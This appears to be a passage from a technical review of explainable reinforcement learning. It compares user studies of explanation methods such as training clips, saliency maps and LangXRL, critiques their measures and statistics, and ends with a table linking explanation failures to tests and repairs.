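Each of Septon and colleagues' questions had three possible answers, so a person guessing at random would average 33 per cent. In the counterfactual study, participants chose one or two of six objects and earned a point if they chose the right object, either alone or with Pac-Man. Only 2 of the 21 possible choices earned a point, so random guessing would score about 10 per cent. A score of 50 per cent in the counterfactual study could therefore be a greater achievement than 60 per cent in Septon and colleagues' study. The saliency study subtracted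 points for mistakes, so its percentage is not a share of right answers.

The counterfactual figure also looks slightly low, since its participants averaged 1.65 out of 3, or 55 per cent. It is more informative to compare them with people in the same study who saw no counterfactuals and averaged 0.8. But researchers can't compare that gain directly with the gain from reward bars. To rank the methods, they would have to test them on the same agents, with the same questions and similar participants, as Towers and colleagues did with their four.

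### Which measures

Towers and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer. The table gives the share of right answers at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training clip | 80.0% (5) | 31.2% (32) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
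| Reward forecast | 56.2% (16) | 30.6% (72) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
| Action description | 55.6% (9) | 28.6% (42) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency map | 21.4% (14) | 16.9% (83) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |

With training clips, accuracy rose with confidence, except for five answers at the lowest confidence level. With the other explanations, confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. People were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about action descriptions, but only 28 per cent of those 220 were correct.

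Participants also rated each explanation overall, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training clip | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Action description | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

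People felt they understood the action descriptions almost as well as the training clips, but they did far worse with the descriptions. They rated the reward forecasts lowest on every question but were more accurate with them than with two of the other explanations. A developer who relied on the ratings would have identified the best explanation but ranked the second-best last.

An action description is a plain sentence about a single move. People probably understood the sentence, but it told them little about the agent's goal. Asking "How well did you understand?" can't distinguish understanding the sentence from understanding the goal.

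Response time is an objective measure, but it is not very informative by itself. People who spent longer on the questions were somewhat more accurate, though the correlation of 0.325 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation. Towers and colleagues also tested whether right and wrong answers took different amounts of time. They found a significant difference only for action descriptions, where right answers took longer (p = 0.029). With four such tests, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck is about 19 per cent.

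Participants can also benefit from an explanation without liking it. In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, people who saw its counterfactuals identified strategies better than people who saw none, but were no more satisfied. Some complained about visual flaws in the generated images. People who saw an older kind of counterfactual were significantly less satisfied than people who saw none (3.20 out of 5, compared with 3.77), even though they scored higher on average at identifying strategies (1.18, compared with 0.8).

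Septon and colleagues found that reward bars improved accuracy but did not raise ratings above those for HIGHLIGHTS videos. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary helped 20 people answer questions about how several agents coordinated, but the ratings showed only a limited preference for it. The researchers suggest that people may have been used to the flowchart layout of the older summaries.

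Users' ratings sometimes match their performance. In the study by Huber and colleagues, HIGHLIGHTS clips improved both people's answers about strategy and their satisfaction. Reward bars substantially improved performance in Septon's study, so Towers and colleagues overstate the agreement when they write that Septon's study, the counterfactual study and their own all found poor performance despite high confidence. Together, the studies show only that a developer can't assume ratings will match performance.

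Ratings are still worth collecting alongside objective scores. Gyevnar and Towers note that ratings can indicate whether people are likely to adopt an explanation. A driver who dislikes a helpful explanation may switch it off. Confidence ratings also reveal false certainty, which may leave people worse off than having no explanation.

### Checks on the participants

A wrong answer is informative only if the participant understood the question. Towers and colleagues removed people who got both of two introductory questions wrong, but several of those who remained said the survey or its explanations had confused them, so some of the low scores may reflect poor instructions. Huber and colleagues set a stricter standard by having participants play *Ms. Pac-Man* first and requiring them to pass a quiz before they could continue.

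Participants can understand the instructions and still click through without reading. Towers and colleagues had no attention checks after the introduction and say they would add them. Such checks can remove many people. The *RACCER* study kept 121 of its 153 participants. Huber and colleagues recorded whether participants played each video, and excluded 5 people from one analysis and 11 from another for watching too little.

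Any rule for removing participants should apply equally to every group. *GANterfactual-RL* excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals, gave nonsensical answers or finished unusually fast. The first rule couldn't exclude anyone in the no-explanation group. That group kept all 30 participants, while the group with the new counterfactuals shrank from 30 to 23. If the seven removed were less attentive than average, removing them made the explanation look better. But this can't account for the whole result, because even if all seven had scored zero, their group would have averaged about 1.27, still well above 0.8.

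### Checks on the agents and questions

As in tests of language models' explanations, some of the agents should act in ways that people don't expect, like the one that tried to lose a life. For the car, a developer could include an agent that stops at green lights because its designers accidentally rewarded it for waiting.

The agents also have to pursue their goals well enough that their behavior matches the answer scored as correct. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes made poor moves. If an agent that is supposed to survive runs into a ghost, a participant who answers "lose a life" has read the evidence correctly but gets no credit.

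Users can answer a test question from clues other than the explanation. Huber and colleagues covered the score on the screen because people could otherwise have picked the better agent without looking at how it played. They also made ten different sets of random clips so that one unusually good or bad set couldn't determine the result.

Finally, each person has to answer enough questions. With four questions, a developer who wants to exclude about 95 per cent of guessers has to require three right answers. But someone who can identify the goal 53 per cent of the time would pass that test only about 36 per cent of the time. With twelve questions, requiring six right answers excludes about as many guessers, and the same person would pass 69 per cent of the time.

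Towers and colleagues suggest showing each participant three kinds of explanation instead of four and asking ten or twelve questions about each. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used ten questions for each of two methods. Its participants first saw an example of each explanation and the reasoning they might use to answer. This makes the task clearer, but it may teach people a method that ordinary users would not have found on their own.

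Asking each person more questions can't make up for having too few people. *GANterfactual-RL* calculated in advance that it needed 28 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. It recruited 30 per group to allow for exclusions, but the group that saw the paper's own counterfactuals still ended up five people short.

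## Choosing a repair without causing another failure

Most repairs to an explanation have side effects. Pruning a decision tree can bring back oversimplification, and adding saliency maps to reward bars can overload people. Even rewriting an explanation in ordinary language, which seems to change only the wording, can make a poorly supported explanation sound as reliable as a well-supported one.

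### Fluent sentences with little behind them

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* measured this effect with 41 questions about three agents that play *Crafter*. A language model scored each explanation for fluency. It also drew five predictions from each explanation, and the faithfulness score is the share that proved right. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| What the user receives | Fluency | Faithfulness |
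|---|---|---|
| Raw output from explanation tools | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Text by a language model with no tools | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Text by a language model with tools | 0.99 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Text with tools, after testing its claims on the agent | 0.97 | 0.46 |

The untested text was far more fluent than the raw output but no more faithful. The model with no tools could not examine the agent, and a reader could not have told this from its writing.

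For the last row, the language model split its draft into separate claims, tested the doubtful ones by changing the state and running the agent again, and then deleted or rewrote those that failed. For example, if a draft said that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, the model could remove the iron and check whether the agent still made the pickaxe. When the model only reflected on its draft without testing it, faithfulness stayed at 0.18.

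The tests increased usage from about 14,900 to 38,700 tokens (word fragments) per question. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether the more faithful text improves understanding.

Testing claims one at a time can also reject true ones. When the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing, the car still brakes if the model removes only one of them. The procedure rejects a claim when the action stays the same without the supposed cause, so it could delete both "because the light is red" and "because someone is crossing" unless one of its tests removes the light and the pedestrian together.

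### How LangXRL builds an explanation

Wu and colleagues designed a system called LangXRL to avoid all four failures that they had identified in their interviews. It produces sentences, as a rationale generator does, but takes its evidence from the agent instead of from people's remarks:

1. An image-recognition network finds the objects in the current image.
2. LangXRL masks one object and gives the agent the altered image.
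3. It compares the probabilities of the agent's actions before and after the change. The difference is the object's influence.
4. It links influences from one time step to the next in a graph.
5. It finds the strongest cause and the strongest effect of the decision, and puts them into a template.

The measure in step 3 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D_{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

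Here P(a) is the original probability of action a, Q(a) is its probability after masking, and M(a) is the average of the two. The result is 0 if masking changes nothing and 1 if the agent switches completely to other actions.

The graph has a layer for each time step and a node for each object. LangXRL links objects in neighbouring layers if the influence between them is above a threshold. Measuring the influence of every earlier object on every decision directly would take work that grows with the square of the episode's length, and would miss indirect influences.

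Suppose a pedestrian entered the road two time steps ago. She influenced a van at 0.3, and the van now influences the car at 0.2. She influenced a taxi more strongly, at 0.5, but the taxi influences the car at only 0.1. LangXRL treats these numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from the pedestrian to the car's decision. Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, which is 0.2 through the van and 0.1 through the taxi, so the pedestrian's total influence is 0.3.

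However, LangXRL bases its explanation on the route with the largest sum. It therefore picks the taxi's route (0.6) over the van's (0.5), even though the van influences the car twice as much as the taxi does.

Wu and colleagues give this example of a finished sentence: "I observed a pedestrian is moving rightward, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian." The first part reports a measured influence, but the last part presents an effect of braking as its purpose, which the graph can't establish. If braking mainly caused a van behind to slow down, the same template would produce "I brake to slow the van."

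The method also needs action probabilities for every object whose reactions it measures. Cars controlled by agents have them, but pedestrians and traffic lights don't, and Wu and colleagues don't explain how they handled those.

### LangXRL at the red light

To apply this method to the car at the junction, suppose the car converts the gap between its two Q-values into a probability of braking:

$$P(\text{brake}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q_{\text{brake}} - Q_{\text{keep}})/4}}$$

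The 4 is arbitrary and leaves the car slightly unpredictable. Also suppose that the car treats a masked light as green and a masked pedestrian as an empty crossing.

| Masked object | Braking's advantage in Q-value | Probability of braking | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 99.6% | – |
| Pedestrian | 12.1 | 95.4% | 0.015 |
| Light | 4.0 | 73.2% | 0.135 |
| Both | −5.9 | 18.7% | 0.61 |

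Masking one object at a time gives the light about nine times as much influence as the pedestrian. The template allows only one cause, so the explanation would begin "I observed that the light is red." With a threshold of 0.05, the graph would have no link from the pedestrian to the car. But the two objects together have an influence of 0.61, four times the sum of their separate influences.

The result is worse if the car always takes the action with the higher Q-value, because LangXRL then can't find either cause of the braking. The car still brakes when LangXRL masks the pedestrian and when it masks the light, so both influences are exactly zero.

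Wu and colleagues acknowledge that two factors can matter equally, and suggest reporting every cause above a threshold. That would help only with causes that show up when objects are masked one at a time. To find joint causes, a developer would also have to mask pairs of objects, and an image with 20 objects has 190 pairs. A longer list of causes could also overload the user.

### The test with 14 participants

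Wu and colleagues recruited seven developers and seven people who used those developers' agents. Everyone tried LangXRL and a rationale generator like the one Ehsan and colleagues built. The tasks were simulated driving among 150 cars and 30 pedestrians, and small battles in *StarCraft II*.

To test fault-finding, the researchers overrode the agent's decision at ten time steps in each task and asked the developers to report abnormal behaviour. All participants then took over one car or one soldier and worked with the remaining agents for ten episodes. At the end, they rated both systems from 1 to 7.

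| Measure | LangXRL | Rationale generator |
|---|---|---|
| Planted driving faults found | 87.1% (61 of 70) | 66.2% |
| Successful drives | 90.3% | 68.4% |
| *StarCraft II* games won | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| Median rating: enough detail about reasoning | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Median rating: consistent with behaviour | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Median rating: reasonable in most situations | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median rating: easy to understand | 4.5 | 5.0 |

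The ratings suggest that LangXRL reduced oversimplification and inconsistency from human labels, had little effect on failure to transfer, and slightly increased overload. Wu and colleagues blame the lower rating for ease on the extra displays that highlight past events. Users could also edit past observations to see how the agent's behaviour changed, but some didn't know how to do this effectively, and in long episodes they often didn't know where to start.

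### Why the results are hard to interpret

LangXRL came with an interactive display, while the rationales appeared as plain text, so the study can't separate the benefit of LangXRL's explanations from that of its display. The study also had no group without explanations. A rationale generator can make almost any action sound reasonable, so developers might have found more than 66.2 per cent of the faults by only watching the agent.

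Wu and colleagues don't say whether everyone used the systems in the same order. If the rationale generator came first, practice could account for some of the improvement.

The planted faults may also have been unusually easy to expose. Because the researchers changed the action after the agent had chosen it, the action no longer matched what was influencing the agent. One developer noticed these mismatches in *StarCraft II*, such as an agent attacking while the system highlighted its low health. A fault inside the agent might leave no mismatch. For example, if a car's designers forgot to include a penalty for hitting people, the car would drive towards a pedestrian because of the green light, and LangXRL could correctly report the light as the reason.

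The study also didn't check whether the explanations were faithful. One participant concluded from LangXRL that the car never braked below 3 miles per hour unless the light turned red. That would be useful to a driver, but Wu and colleagues don't report testing it. Their masks also create images the agent would never encounter, a problem LangXRL shares with many saliency methods.

Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The abstract gives gains of 25.1 per cent in driving and 16.9 per cent in *StarCraft II*, but the figures in the results give differences of 21.9 and 13.7 percentage points, or relative gains of 32 and 27 per cent. The rationale generator's 66.2 per cent does not correspond to a whole number of faults out of 70. Fourteen people with ten episodes each would make 140 episodes, but none of the four success rates corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 140.

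The rate of false reports is more misleading. Developers using LangXRL made 94 reports about the driving agents. Of these, 61 identified planted faults, and other practitioners judged that 27 of the other 33 also described abnormal behaviour, leaving six false reports. Wu and colleagues give the rate as 18.2 per cent (6 of 33), but by their own definition it should be 6.4 per cent (6 of 94). This error makes LangXRL look worse. They give 30.7 per cent for the rationale generator without the counts, so a reader can't correct the comparison.

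The differences in performance are large enough to make the approach worth testing again, but Wu and colleagues report no significance tests.

### Answering "Why didn't you do something else?"

A user who asks about an agent's action often expected a different one. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, built a method around that expectation. While the agent trains, a separate network for each source of reward learns how strongly that source influences each state and action:

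$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

Here r_c is the reward from source c, and s′ is the next state. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so a large penalty counts as a strong influence. When the user suggests another action, a simulator plays out both courses of action, and the program compares the average influences along each.

For the car, the explanation might be "If I keep my speed, I will pass through an area influenced by the red light and the pedestrian; braking feels safer." Unlike LangXRL's template, this one can include both reasons.

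But "influence" here differs from the risk the agent expects to take, because the maximum in the formula assumes that the agent will next do whatever leads most strongly to that source, even if that source is a penalty. The pedestrian's influence therefore reflects how easily the car could hit her, which stays high even if the car is certain to stop. Reward decomposition avoids this problem because all its parts assume the same next action. "Feels safer" also attributes a feeling to the agent that nobody has measured.

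Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the method with 81 people, who predicted whether an agent would go up or down in a small grid with dangerous objects. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong and had something to learn. These are the shares who were right in both of the next two rounds:

| Explanation | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 85.7% |
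| Average Q-values of the two routes | 66.7% |
| Map of expected future reward | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was significant. With about 20 people per group, the study can't show that experiential explanations are better than Q-values.

The researchers also tested how often the influence networks, when combined, chose the same action as the agent. Adding up the influences matched the agent's choice 72 per cent of the time, and combining them with a trained classifier matched it 76 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 83 per cent where at least one influence was fairly strong. The explanations are therefore better grounded than a guess, but their networks still differ from the agent in many states. A developer also has to train the networks alongside the agent, so the method is a poor repair for an agent already in use.

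A later study by some of the same researchers, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), showed people what would have had to be different for the agent to take the action they expected. A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. The study added a second network that works backwards from an action and its result to the situation before it. When the user names the action they expected, the first network predicts its result, and the second draws the situation that should have preceded it.

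The 70 participants watched agents fail to make coffee in a version of *Crafter* because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. All saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw, for each snapshot, an image of what the agent had expected. Those with the images identified the cause 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for the others. Guessing would have been right one time in 16. People with the images also reported significantly lower workload and took about as long as the others.

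This is one of the few repairs that added information and also made the explanation easier to use. But the task suited it very well, because Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in one fixed setting. The expected image was therefore close to a picture of the normal kitchen, and participants could spot the difference by comparing the two images. An ordinary photograph of the training setting might have helped as much, and a group that received one would have shown whether the world model was necessary.

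The second network learns which situations came before an action in training, but it may draw an image in which the agent wouldn't choose that action. A developer can test for this by giving the image to the agent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the images may be unreliable in situations far from the training data. Participants who saw the images trusted the agents significantly more, even though they had watched the agents fail in all four tasks.

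### Letting users choose what to see

Another way to limit overload is to show details only when users ask for them. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search recordings of an agent. The user picks a starting situation, an ending situation and an optional condition from menus, and the system finds matching clips. For instance, a user can ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4.

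For the car at the junction, a safety reviewer could ask for every clip that starts with a pedestrian on the crossing and a green light. HIGHLIGHTS may leave that moment out because, by the agent's own estimates, little is at stake. But the reviewer has to think of asking, the search can find only recorded situations, and the clips still don't show why the car acted as it did.

The researchers first let people type questions in ordinary language, but requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" were too vague to search for. The menus are more precise but take some learning. Even the simple version for motorway driving allows 30,000 queries.

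In one study, 40 non-experts matched queries to clips or descriptions after about ten minutes of training. They were right about 90 per cent of the time on four of the six questions. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. Some wanted fewer options, but many wanted to specify more, such as the car's speed.

In a second study, people with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in agents. Amitai and colleagues report that participants did better with the search system than with HIGHLIGHTS, and that they used the search system to form and reject their own theories.

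A language model could make such systems easier to use. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that takes questions in ordinary language, passes them to several explanation tools and returns text with charts. The *Crafter* results are a reason to test the text's claims on the agent, even when the text reads well.

When a repair changes the agent, users need to know whether it worked. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct an agent's moves in a grid game and then judge whether the updated agent was better. One group saw the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected, and another saw them on the board where the versions' scores differed most. The analysis included 280 people across these and two other groups.

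When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the contrasting board judged it correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who saw the familiar board. The familiar board was better for recognising when an update had helped on that board. People who saw it were right 89.8 per cent of the time in those cases, compared with 77.7 per cent for those who saw the contrasting board. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw.

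Choosing the contrasting board requires a correct score. For example, if a self-driving car's designers forget the penalty for hitting people and use the same rewards to choose the clips, the clips may not include the junction where the new version is dangerous. The case with the largest difference between versions can also be unusual, so a developer should show how often the update helps and how often it harms.

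### From symptom to repair

Developers should check whether an explanation is right before making it easier to read, since a clearer version of a wrong explanation is easier to believe. After any repair, they should repeat the tests for the other failures, starting with the test for the risk in the last column.

| Symptom | Likely failure | Test to confirm it | Repair | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
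| The explanation repeats what the agent did, or is wrong about sophisticated behaviour | Oversimplification | Measure fidelity separately on important states and on failures | Use a larger surrogate, or let users search for clips | Overload; users may not know what to ask |
| The explanation is right on familiar roads and wrong at a roundabout | Failure to transfer | Hold back whole roads or levels and measure fidelity there | Fit the surrogate to more varied states, or measure the agent's response directly | A bigger model that is harder to read; misleading results from unnatural images |
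| The same reason accompanies opposite actions, or depends on something the agent can't know | Inconsistency from human labels | Change only the stated cause and see whether the action changes | Build explanations from measurements of the agent, and test each claim | Missing joint causes; higher cost; harder displays |
| Users run out of time, or can read the explanation but not apply it | Overload | Ask questions with known answers, then remove detail and compare | Show the largest differences first and the rest on request; use ordinary language | Omitted reasons; fluent text with weak evidence |
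| The agent acts erratically after small changes | A brittle agent, which no explanation can repair | Change one thing at a time and measure the agent's reward | Retrain the agent in varied settings | Old explanations no longer apply; the update may do harm |
| Trust rises but predictions don't improve | Misplaced trust, which can accompany any of the four failures | Include faulty agents and harmful updates in the user test | Show failures and contrasting clips | Users may reject a good agent because of one unusual clip |
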